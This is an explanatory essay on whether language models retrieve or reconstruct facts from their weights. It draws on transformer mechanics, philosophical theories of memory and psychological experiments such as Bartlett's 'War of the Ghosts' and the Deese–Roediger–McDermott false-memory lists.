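# Retrieval and reconstruction in recalling facts from neural network weights

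## How a network answers a factual question from its weights

A large language model, a neural network that continues text, will correctly name the capital of France even without a document to consult or a search engine. The answer must then come from the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the network transforms its input. Researchers disagree about how this happens. On one account, the network retrieves the fact by reading out something that training left behind for that fact in particular. On the other, it reconstructs the fact when asked, using the wording of the question, general knowledge and whatever partial traces remain. Psychologists draw a similar contrast for human memory, and researchers applied it to neural networks decades before large language models existed.

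### One prompt, step by step

Researchers like prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" because the right continuation is a single word. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the model's basic task as next-token prediction, which means computing a probability for each token that could come next in a sequence. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. One vocabulary might split the Merkel prompt into eight tokens, including "Mer" and "kel", while another might keep "Merkel" whole.

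The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector). A token has the same embedding in every context, so "tongue" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about languages as in one about dentistry. The model also encodes each token's place in the sequence. From then on, it keeps one vector for each position in the prompt, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

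These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96. Each layer in the standard design, the transformer, has two parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains both parts plainly.

The first part is attention, which mixes in information from other positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. The model compares the query at one position with the key at each position it can draw on, by multiplying them entry by entry and summing. It converts these scores into shares that add up to one, then uses the shares to weight the values and adds them together. In an invented example, the shares at the final token "is" are 0.6 for "kel", 0.3 for "tongue" and 0.1 for everything else, so most of the information "is" receives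 comes from the end of the surname. A layer runs many such units, called attention heads, in parallel.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that an attention head takes input only from the current position and earlier ones. The vector at "Angela" therefore cannot depend on the "Merkel" that follows, and the last token of the surname is the first position where the network has the full name.

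The second part of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a function that suppresses weak signals, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. According to Beckmann and Queloz, MLPs hold more than two thirds of a model's weights. Many researchers regard them as the main store of facts. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of an idealised network in which one entry of the longer vector responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight connects that entry to "in San Francisco". "Merkel" and "German" could be connected in the same way. In real networks, they add, individual entries rarely correspond to individual things.

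Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, since it does no processing of its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update at layer ℓ in one line, here with *a* for what attention adds and *m* for what the MLP adds:

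$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

After the last layer, L, the vector at a position is thus the starting embedding plus every addition along the way:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units do this, perhaps to free up room.

The last step uses only the vector at "is". The model rescales it and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "German" scored 9, "French" 5 and "the" 3, the probabilities would be about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The model picks or samples a token from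 this distribution. When an answer needs several tokens, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again.

Researchers can also apply the final readout to the vector at an intermediate layer. This technique, the "logit lens", gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Beckmann and Queloz report that successive layers mostly refine a prediction and seldom replace it with a radically different one. The architecture does not fix a single point at which the answer to a factual question appears.

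### What lasts and what vanishes

The numbers in the embedding table and all the matrices are weights. Training adjusts them a little after each batch of text to make the model's predictions less wrong, and after training they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The vectors that the model computes between the prompt and "German" are activations. They belong to one run on one input, and the model doesn't use them again once the answer is complete.

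If a model can answer the Merkel question today and again next week, whatever it has kept in between must be in the weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan. The weights encode the link between Jordan and basketball even when the model isn't processing anything about him, much as a person believes that Paris is in France while thinking about something else. The activations carry the link only while the model is processing it. In one trivial sense, then, a network produces every answer afresh, because it computes new activations each time. Both accounts accept this, but they differ over what is in the weights and how it gets into the answer.

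A model can also answer a question correctly by using text in its prompt instead of knowledge in its weights. A user can paste in Merkel's biography, or the software around the model can run a web search and insert the results. Attention can then carry "German" forward from that text, and the model would only need to know how to read. Tests of what a model has learned have to exclude such text. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, is meant for models without tools, and it separates the knowledge in the weights (often called parametric knowledge) from a model's skill with a supplied text. The parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which a model has very probably seen in training. This makes a wrong answer less likely to mean that the model never encountered the fact.

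A model can draw on both its weights and its prompt for an answer, and the two can disagree. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) uses prompts that begin with a false statement, such as that Catherine Deneuve's mother tongue is Dutch, and then ask about the same person. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) took facts that a model already answered correctly and with high confidence, opened the prompt with "Imagine that" and a false version, and repeated the question. For facts that have one answer and do not change, the six models, all with 7 billion weights, switched to the false answer in between 30% and 73% of cases. Neither the weights nor the prompt reliably overrode the other. The exact rates matter less than this, because the models are small by current standards and "imagine that" is an odd instruction to give before a factual question.

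### What counts as a fact

Most research on factual recall represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Angela Merkel, native language, German". The public database Wikidata holds huge numbers of facts in this form. A researcher takes a triple, writes a template for the relation ("The mother tongue of … is"), fills in the subject and checks whether the model supplies the object. This format lets researchers turn one relation into thousands of questions, word each in several ways and mark the answers automatically. Fierro and colleagues built 47,000 queries from 35 relations.

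A simple triple does not suit every fact. Many relations have more than one right object. Germany borders nine countries, so a prompt for its neighbour has nine right answers. Many facts also change over time. The goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon played for Paris Saint-Germain in 2018 but not in 2023, and a triple has no place for the date. The six models scored between 48 and 59 on facts with a single permanent answer and between 17 and 32 on facts that change, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between the model's words and the right answer. Native language, the relation in the Merkel prompt, was among the easiest, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers.

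Other knowledge is hard to write as a triple without distorting it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) deliberately avoids the format and asks, for instance, what condition caused Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before doctors revived her. Expressing this as subject, relation and object would require inventing a relation that applies to almost nobody else. Explanations, stories and practical know-how fit even less well. Findings about triples therefore apply mainly to isolated, nameable facts with short answers, which are also the facts for which a stored record is easiest to imagine.

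### A database, a calculator and a network

A database is one of three quite different devices that can answer a factual question correctly. It stores a record for Angela Merkel at some address, and a query goes to that address and returns the record. The record existed before the query and remains after it. An administrator can delete it without changing the record for Helmut Kohl. If the answer is wrong, either the record is wrong or the query went to the wrong address.

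A pocket calculator computes 36 + 59 by applying a procedure to the two numbers, so it can produce 95 even if nobody has ever added them before. It doesn't store a list of sums, so there is no entry for 95 to find or delete.

A trained network resembles each of these in some respects. One step, the embedding table, works just like a database, because a token's number in the vocabulary picks out a row. But that row belongs to a word or a piece of a word, so "Merkel" and "Mercator" may share the row for "Mer". After that the network only multiplies, adds and applies fixed functions, with no instruction to fetch a person's mother tongue. In 1986 McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described the contrast in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, for the much smaller networks of their day. They wrote that in most models of memory, knowledge is a static copy of a pattern, and retrieval means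 finding the copy. In their own models, "the patterns themselves are not stored", and the network instead keeps the connection strengths that allow it to re-create them.

Language models differ from Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

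A calculator is also a poor comparison, at least for facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. This is calculation rather than lookup in a memorised table, though it differs from the method taught in schools. But 95 follows from 36 and 59, whereas nothing in the letters of "Angela Merkel" implies that her mother tongue is German. Information that points to German must have entered the weights during training.

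A model that gives "German" as Merkel's mother tongue may not have learned it as a fact about her. It could infer the answer from her German-sounding name, or just from having learned that she was chancellor of Germany. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The researchers examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as cases of recall. In 510 of them, the model probably relied on such a shortcut. They also made up people and found many prompts about them that models answered the same way across several wordings, even though the weights can't contain facts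 about people who never existed.

A network can answer a longer question by combining smaller facts. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a representation of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So Claude had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. This leaves open whether the network retrieved or reconstructed each of those two facts.

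That is the question the trained network raises: when the right word comes out, did training leave a state specific to this fact, which the prompt served to read out, or did the network assemble the answer from materials that serve many other answers as well? Writing out the arithmetic does not decide it. Beckmann shows why with a single matrix multiplication. Let the incoming vector have entries $x_i$, and let $w_i$ be row *i* of the matrix. The output is then

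$$y = \sum_i x_i\, w_i$$

Read this way, each row is a stored list of associations, and the input determines how strongly each list comes through, which sounds like retrieval. But one can compute the same output one entry at a time:

$$y_k = \sum_i x_i\, w_{ik}$$

The two formulas give identical numbers, although every entry is now a combination of all the inputs, which sounds like construction. Beckmann suggests that whether the weights concentrate on a few inputs or spread over many might distinguish retrieval from construction in a real network, but leaves open whether this would work.

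Whether a network retrieves facts or reconstructs them affects how one should judge its errors. When a database gives a false answer, a record is wrong and someone can correct it. If a network reconstructs facts, there may be no faulty entry to correct, because the process that produces true answers may also produce false ones when it has too little information. Anthropic's researchers describe a case of this sort, in which Claude recognises a person's name, has no other information about the person, and produces a plausible falsehood.

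The distinction between retrieval and reconstruction also affects claims about what a model contains. An engineer can count the records in a database. Someone who wants a fact about herself removed from a language model, or who wants to know how many facts the model holds, first has to know whether the model stores facts as separate items or only has weights from which it can produce the sentence when given the right words.

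## What retrieval and reconstruction mean

Retrieval is recall that reads out a lasting state specific to the recalled item. Reconstruction is recall that builds its output from the cue, general knowledge and any remaining partial traces. The cue is the part of the input that prompts recall, such as a person's name and a question about her. A trace is the lasting change that results from learning an item and later helps produce its recall. Both definitions describe how an answer is produced, so the answer alone rarely shows which one applies.

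Bensusan (2025), in *When remembering gets it wrong*, puts the relation between what memory keeps and what it gives back in a formula:

$$y = f(x_1, \ldots, x_n, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

Here *y* is the recalled content, each *x* is something retained, and each *a* is an addition made after storage, such as new information or a change of circumstances. In pure retrieval, the output depends on only one *x*, and *f* just decodes it. The more the output depends on the other terms, the more reconstructive the recall is. Bensusan believes that the additions always affect what is recalled, which would make pure retrieval impossible. The definitions neither assume nor exclude this, and they allow one act of recall to combine retrieval and reconstruction.

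### Four tests of retrieval

Recall is retrieval in the full sense if it passes four tests:

- Persistence: a state specific to the item exists before the cue arrives and remains after the answer.
- Separability: someone could remove or change that state and leave other items as they were.
- Causal dependence: the system gives the answer because it learned the item.
- Origin of the detail: the particulars in the answer come from the trace, and not from the cue or from general knowledge.

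Neuroscientists use a similar list when they look for an engram, the physical trace of a memory in the brain. *Engrams reconsidered* (O'Sullivan, 2025) defines an engram as a lasting change caused by learning that can become active again, preserves content until recall, and lies dormant in between. The list doesn't include separability, so a change could meet every condition while sharing all its cells with other memories.

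### Five ordinary cases

| Case | Persistence | Separability | Causal dependence | Origin of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | Yes | Yes | Yes | All from the file |
| Archive with a shared dictionary | Yes | In part | Yes | All from the archive, some of it from shared entries |
| Blurred photograph, sharpened by guesswork | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outlines from the photograph, fine detail from elsewhere |
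| Program that prints digits of pi | No | No | No | From a formula |
| Person working out 17 × 6 | No | No | No | From the question and smaller sums |

A text file that holds a friend's address is the standard example of retrieval. Like a database record, it passes the first two tests, and every character appears on the screen because someone typed it.

The compressed archive is harder to classify. A compression program can save space by putting phrases that recur in many files into one dictionary and replacing each occurrence with a short pointer. Each letter in the archive is then stored as a list of pointers, plus any words that occur nowhere else. Erasing the list removes only that letter, but altering a dictionary entry changes every letter that uses it. The program has to assemble the letter, but it reproduces the original exactly. In *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, Michaelian and Robins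 (2018) distinguish the idea that recall has to regenerate content that memory does not hold explicitly from the idea that recall adds content that the original experience lacked. Unpacking the archive regenerates the letter without adding content.

Sharpening a photograph adds detail that the blurred image lacks. A program that has learned from many portraits what faces look like will draw eyelashes on a blurred face. The position of the eyes comes from the photograph, while the lashes come from the portraits. The origin test can therefore give different results for different details of one answer.

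Whether something passes the tests of persistence and separability can depend on what we count as the item. A short program can print the thousandth decimal digit of pi by applying a formula. No part of the program corresponds to that digit in particular, so there is nothing to delete, and the programmer didn't need to know the digit. But if the item is the number pi itself, the program passes both tests, because it lasts and concerns only pi.

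Someone who has never seen 17 × 6 can work it out by adding 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42 to get 102. She probably knows 7 × 6 by heart, so her calculation includes some retrieval. If she remembers the total tomorrow, she will retrieve it instead of calculating it again.

In all five cases persistence and causal dependence occur together, but either can occur without the other. A file can sit unused on the disk while its owner reads the same address from an email. Bertrand Russell proposed causal dependence without persistence, in which a past experience could cause recall directly, with no lasting trace in between. Bernecker, who sets out to refute this idea of "mnemic causation", argues that an account of memory needs traces.

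### Three distinctions that cut across this one

Whether an answer was retrieved or reconstructed does not determine whether it is true. Looking up an address in a text file is pure retrieval, but the address will be wrong if it was mistyped. An image-sharpening program reconstructs detail, and it may put an eyelash exactly where there was one. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) describes a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells him that it was green, and in time he comes to remember it that way, so his memory becomes accurate through something he learned after the crash. Such cases are easy to miss because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* points out, people sometimes use "remember" only when the memory is correct.

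The distinction between retrieval and reconstruction also differs from the one between memorising and generalising. Memorisation is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what general patterns would give it. The term describes what a system holds, not how it produces an answer. For example, the blurred portrait holds information about one particular face, yet the sharpened version is partly a reconstruction, while a pupil who recites the formula for the area of a circle retrieves a generalisation.

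Finally, an item can be stored without being accessible. An encrypted file still exists after its owner loses the password, but nobody can retrieve its contents. An item can also be accessible without being stored, as the digits of pi are to anyone with a program that computes them.

### The causal theory of memory

Philosophers have asked a closely related question about people: what makes a thought about the past a memory, and not just an accurate idea of what happened? One traditional view, which *Simulationism and Memory Traces* calls the philosopher's view, is that memory reproduces a past event from content preserved in a trace. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave this view its most influential form in their paper "Remembering" (1966). They set three basic conditions, which Sutton and Windhorst quote in full:

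- The person now represents the past thing, within certain limits of accuracy. Saying something, picturing it and painting it can all be ways of representing it.
- If the thing was public, such as a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, such as an itch, it was the person's own.
- The past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, in the person, which was finally operative in producing the representation.

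The last of these makes the theory causal. Michaelian and Robins explain the need for it with the story of Roger, who sees a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. He starts inventing stories about his life, and one of them happens to match the show in every detail. Roger observed the show and now represents it accurately, but only by luck.

A cause can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result at the same time without it. Suppose someone remembers that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden but could also have guessed it from her name. The memory produced the answer, even though that person would have given the same answer without it. Checking whether an answer disappears when the learning is removed is therefore only a rough check of causal dependence.

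Remembering an event takes more than a causal connection to it, as Martin and Deutscher show with an example. A man named Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out his memory of the first, and Gray then tells him the details. Later Kent forgets that conversation but keeps the details. His experience of the accident caused his present account of it, but only through Gray. Philosophers call this relearning. To exclude it, Martin and Deutscher add that the states the experience produced in the person must help produce his account when someone prompts him. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, takes this to require a trace that the event itself produced and that is active when the person recalls it.

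Another addition rules out lasting states of the wrong kind. In a further example from Michaelian and Robins, a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger highly suggestible, and a friend later tells him about the show. Roger believes the friend because the show had a lasting effect on him, but that effect was suggestibility. Martin and Deutscher therefore require the lasting state to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, much as the grooves of a record correspond to the music. Sutton and Windhorst take this to mean that the trace must have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Most later philosophers require only a trace, because they think the structural requirement is too specific about how brains represent things.

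The theory does not require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher imagine a painter who believes he is inventing a scene but is actually painting one from his childhood. They count this as remembering because of where the picture came from. Michaelian and Robins report that Dorothea Debus disagrees. She thinks a real memory must also dispose a person to take it into account when judging what happened, and the painter's picture does not do this.

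Three of the four tests correspond closely to parts of this theory. Causal dependence is the basic causal condition, persistence comes from the clause that excludes Kent, and the origin of the detail is covered by the structural analogue. Martin and Deutscher do not list the fourth test, separability, but Michaelian and Robins argue that they need it. Roger has many memories, so establishing that he remembers the magic show and not his fifth birthday requires telling the causal chain from the show apart from the others. Langland-Hassan calls such traces "monogamous" because each comes from one event and serves to recall only that event.

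### Remembering without a stored copy

In *Mental Time Travel*, Kourken Michaelian asks how remembering an event differs from merely imagining it. He answers with the simulation theory, which holds that remembering is a kind of imagining. The theory's central condition, as Álvarez states it in *Remembering and relearning*, is that a properly functioning system for constructing episodes must produce the representation, aiming to represent an event from the person's own past. Roughly, the system functions properly if it tends to produce accurate results. It can use traces of other events, but it needs no trace of the event it represents.

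Michaelian starts from psychological research suggesting that a single system is behind both remembering the past and imagining the future. A future event cannot have left a trace, so the system can build an episode without one. Recall of a real event also normally includes some content from other sources, and the share that comes from the event itself ranges from most of it to only a little. Simulationists argue that if the same process is at work when none of the content comes from the event, that case is not fundamentally different.

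This last step is open to question. A sharpening program performs the same operations on a blurred portrait as on random specks, and it may produce a convincing face from either, but only the face produced from the portrait is a picture of a particular person.

Michaelian accepts some surprising consequences of the simulation theory, including that relearning can count as remembering. Langland-Hassan adds another. A runner sees from his exercise log that he exercised 459 days ago, and he knows he has had the same shoes for two years, so he can accurately picture himself tying them that day. On the theory, he apparently remembers doing so, along with every other time he has tied them. Langland-Hassan grants that a simulationist could accept this too, but he thinks ordinary remembering is a deeper problem. An hour after a trip to a familiar grocery store, a shopper can report what she did there.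 If she already had everything she needed to picture such a trip, the theory has to explain why her memory of this one depends on having made it.

Markus Werning's trace minimalism is the view that remembering requires a causal link to the event but no stored content. In his account, an experience leaves only sparse information about the brain's state at the time. Recall combines this trace with regularities learned over a lifetime, and only the resulting scene represents anything.

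In *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* (2025), Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues built a neural network to show that this can work. The network turns a picture of a two-digit numeral into a set of codes, deletes some of them at random and stores the rest as a trace. At recall, a second network fills in the missing codes. It was trained on numerals divisible by three, from which it learned which digits go together. The researchers counted a digit as reliably recalled if a classifier could identify it at least 80% of the time. With the trace alone, the classifier reached 80% only when no more than 25% of the codes were missing. With the gaps filled in, it reached 80% with up to 62% missing, provided the numeral was divisible by three. The recalled digits also looked more typical than the originals.

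The network shows that a reliable answer can come from a trace too sparse to identify the item by itself, but it is less clear that such a trace has no content. Righetti and colleagues treat a trace as lacking content when the classifier's accuracy falls below a threshold they chose. With about 63% of the codes missing and none filled in, the classifier still got whole numerals right about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of guessing among a hundred numerals. Each picture also left its own trace, so the model resembles the sharpened photograph. It passes every test except the test of origin, which much of the detail fails.

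### Robins's objection to distributed traces

A different problem arises when events do not leave separate traces. In a distributed memory, each item affects many connections, each of which serves many items. Álvarez gives the example of a pattern that links colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner. Several similar events strengthen this pattern, and it can later help someone remember both a conference and a summer school.

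Several philosophers had combined the causal theory with traces of this kind. In 2016 Sarah Robins argued that the combination fails. In a passage that Langland-Hassan quotes, she writes that distributed traces "do not have individually distinguishable causal histories". The causal theory separates remembering from relearning by following a chain from the present thought back to the event. If every experience adjusts the same connections, then Gray's retelling adjusts them too, and there is no separate chain to follow. Robins doesn't herself claim that memory is distributed, only that anyone who believes it is can't use the causal theory to tell remembering from relearning.

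Álvarez considers a weaker condition, that a trace need only come partly from the remembered event. He objects that even this requires the event to have a distinct influence, which a distributed trace does not preserve. But a trace could depend causally on an experience even if no one can later pick out that experience's contribution.

In *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, John Sutton and Gerard O'Brien argue that traces can be distributed and still have content, and that such traces are compatible with a causal theory of constructive memory. Langland-Hassan concedes more to Robins. He compares traces to the props of a theatre company that uses the same kitchen set for every kitchen scene. The set does not determine which event is being performed, so something else must connect the performance to a particular day. His candidates include beliefs and feelings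 about one's own memory. Álvarez replies that someone in Kent's position might lose the trace of an event but keep the belief, so the belief would not rule out relearning.

Langland-Hassan uses his own cooking as evidence that traces are shared. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made oatmeal about once a week for three months and can't remember the first time, although he can picture it accurately. If each occasion had left its own recording, it is hard to see why the later ones should have made him forget the first. Recordings too alike to tell apart would also explain this, but he finds it odd that a brain would keep storing them. The example makes shared traces plausible for repeated events, but has less bearing on events that happen once.

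### From remembered events to facts

All these theories concern episodic memory, which is memory of events a person lived through. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is semantic memory, or memory for facts. Both kinds can concern the same event. Sutton and Windhorst mention someone who remembers that a bee stung him when he was eighteen months old, because his family told him, but who cannot remember being stung.

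Some of the conditions don't apply when the item is a fact. A person can remember that Descartes died in Sweden without having observed his death. Relearning is also allowed, since a person who forgets the capital of Australia and looks it up again remembers it as well as anyone. She must have learned the fact, but the occasion doesn't matter, so she still remembers it if fifty encounters with it all strengthened one trace.

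Robins's objection concerns separating one occasion from another, but a similar problem arises when different facts share a trace. If the same connections are used to recall Angela Merkel's native language and Helmut Kohl's, the difficulty is separating those two facts.

Roger's lucky story also has a counterpart, the guess about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from the sound of her name. Someone who applied Michaelian's standard to facts might count the guess as recall if such guesses were reliable enough. It would still not be retrieval, because it does not depend on having learned anything about her birthplace.

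## Evidence that human recall is reconstructive

Philosophers who compare remembering to imagining rely on experiments in which people recalled something other than what they had seen or read. The most famous are by Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who began them in 1913 and described them in *Remembering* (1932). Hermann Ebbinghaus had earlier measured his own memory for lists of meaningless syllables such as SEH and RUP, hoping to keep meaning from affecting the results. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, explains that Bartlett thought this removed the most important part of remembering, people's use of what they already know. Bartlett therefore used stories, faces and drawings.

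### Bartlett's folk tale

"The War of the Ghosts" is a Native American story. Two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them on a raid. One of them goes. During the fight he hears the warriors say he has been wounded, although he feels nothing, and he decides that they are ghosts. He returns home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett wanted to see how educated British readers would deal with a story that had no order obvious to them.

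In Bartlett's method of repeated reproduction, each person read the story "The War of the Ghosts" twice, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and then wrote it again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Accurate versions were rare. The largest changes came in the first attempt, which set the outline for the later ones. After that, people left out details and replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", and by the second attempt more than half of the readers had turned "canoes" into "boats". The place names changed and then disappeared. One reader decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to understand. Bartlett called such changes rationalisation.

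In serial reproduction, each person read the previous person's version instead of the original, as in the game of Telephone. Wagoner reprints a chain of endings in which the "something black" becomes a black thing that rushes from the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit, until the last ending includes only his death.

Another of Bartlett's experiments shows more directly where wrong details come from. He showed 20 people pictures of five military men for ten seconds each and later asked about them, sometimes suggesting a detail the face did not have. Participants sometimes gave one man a feature that belonged to another, but about twice as often they added a feature that none of the five had.

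### What later researchers kept and corrected

Bartlett published sample retellings with almost no statistics, and he did not press his readers to be exact. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure they remembered, and found few errors. They concluded that Bartlett's readers had invented material to make the story complete. But they tested people immediately after the story, and they did not count omissions or substitutions such as "boats" for "canoes".

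As late as 1995, two leading memory researchers wrote that nobody had successfully replicated Bartlett's repeated reproduction results. Bergman and Roediger (1999) replicated them in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, one week and six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted. According to Wagoner, strict instructions affected the results on the first test but not a week later.

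Wheeler and Roediger's *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* identifies the interval between tests as the main reason why Bartlett found that recall declined over repeated tests while other researchers found that it improved. Recall of "The War of the Ghosts" itself can improve when the tests begin soon after reading. Passing material along a chain of people also exaggerates the changes that occur in one person's memory. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two methods using lists of words and found that correct recall stayed constant when one person repeated a list but fell markedly when people passed it along.

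The story was also unusually difficult. In 1959 I. H. Paul wrote a version that filled in the missing connections, and people recalled it more accurately than the original. They did better still with an ordinary story about secretaries. In 1955 Harry Kay reread the original aloud after each attempt, yet people kept repeating the form of their own first version. This suggests that much of the change happens when people first make sense of a story and put it into words, rather than each time they recall it.

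### A word that nobody said

In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott produced a memory error with much simpler material. They adapted a neglected 1959 experiment by James Deese, who had made each list from the words people most often associate with a word he left out. For example, the list for "sleep" includes "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream".

In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down each list straight afterwards, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, while other wrong words appeared for only 14%. On a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words and 86% of the words they had actually heard. They were sure they had heard more than half of the missing words.

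In the second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words. They recalled the missing word for 55% of the lists, compared with 47% of the words from the middle of a list. On the recognition test, they also said whether they "remembered" hearing each word, meaning that they mentally relived it, or just "knew" that it had been there. For lists they had recalled earlier, they said they remembered 72% of the missing words that they accepted, the same proportion as for words that had been on the lists.

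The false memory depends on hearing the list. Students accepted the missing word as one they had heard 16% of the time if they had not heard its list, but 72% of the time if they had heard the list without being asked to recall it. Deese had also found a correlation of 0.87 between how often a list produced the error and how often its words made other people think of the missing one.

These results do not show when the error arises. Hearing "bed" and "tired" may make "sleep" more active in memory without the listener noticing, so that it comes to mind during recall. Or the listener may consciously think of "sleep" while hearing the list and later mistake the thought for something the speaker said. In that case she has a memory trace of the word but is wrong about where it came from. Roediger and McDermott consider both explanations, and only the first clearly involves building a memory at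 the time of recall.

### Schemas and the missing books

Bartlett explained his results using schemas, and defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, interpret this as an unconscious mental structure that represents what many examples of something have in common. Later versions were more specific. David Rumelhart described a schema as having variables whose values come from the particular case (Samiei, Precup and Richards, *The Schema Spectrum*). A schema for houses might have variables for the number of bedrooms and the type of heating, which a person fills in when visiting a new house.

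A schema can also lead people to recall things that were not there. *Memory Distortions* (Van Selst, 2013) describes a 1981 experiment in which Brewer and Treyens left 30 students in an office for 35 seconds, then took them to another room and unexpectedly asked what the office had contained. Nine recalled books, although there were none. People expect books in an academic's office, so a student who remembered the desk and the shelves could easily add books to the memory.

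The same knowledge also helps people remember correctly. According to Samiei and colleagues, people learn new information quickly and accurately when it fits a schema well, but tend to alter information that fits only partly. Something completely unexpected can be easier to remember than something slightly odd. Lew and Howe likewise report that people remember items unrelated to a schema better, and falsely recollect them less often, than items related to it.

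### Gist, exact wording and repair

Gist memory is memory for the general meaning of something, and verbatim memory is memory for its exact form. A person can keep one without the other. In a 1971 experiment by John Bransford and Jeffery Franks, people heard that a rock had rolled down a mountain and crushed a hut and, in a separate sentence, that the hut was tiny. They later felt confident that they had heard a single sentence about the rock crushing the tiny hut, although nobody had spoken it and only its meaning was correct.

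Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store gist and verbatim traces side by side and that verbatim traces usually fade sooner. Consistent with this, Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that recall of the words people heard on the word lists declines with delay, while false recall of the missing word tends to stay high or even increase. The missing word expresses the theme of the list, so anyone who still remembers the theme can produce it.

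General knowledge can also repair a damaged memory trace, a process called redintegration. Suppose a listener retains only "croc-dile" from a word she heard a few seconds ago. Only one English word fits, so she can restore it. If a made-up word were damaged in the same way, she would have to guess the missing part. Psychologists use redintegration to explain why people can repeat longer lists of real words than of made-up ones. The recalled word may be accurate even though part of it came from the listener's vocabulary and not from the trace.

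### What people recall accurately

Many people can recite a nursery rhyme or sing a song without changing a word. In 1913, nearly two decades before Bartlett's book, Philip Ballard found that recall of poetry could improve over repeated tests. Verse is easier to remember exactly because metre and rhyme rule out most changes. Someone who has forgotten the end of "How I wonder what you are" can use the rhythm and the rhyme with "star" to help recall it. Exact recall of a poem can therefore include some reconstruction, although someone who had never learned the poem could not produce it from metre and rhyme alone.

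People can also recall ordinary events well. Val Wynn and Robert Logie repeatedly asked first-year students about their first few days at university and found little forgetting and very few errors. But accuracy does decline. *Memory Distortions Develop Over Time* compares students' later accounts of how they heard the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial with the accounts they gave three days after it. After 15 months, 50% of the accounts were highly accurate and 11% had major errors or distortions. After 32 months, only 29% were highly accurate.

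Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that textbooks have turned Bartlett's work into the claim that memory is always unreliable, partly because he overstated his own findings. Bartlett's book describes a Swazi herdsman who could recall the exact details of cattle sales. One woman remembered two names from "The War of the Ghosts" ten years later, which Bartlett said looked like "the direct re-excitation of certain traces". He later wrote that literal recall was possible but needed "special constricting conditions".

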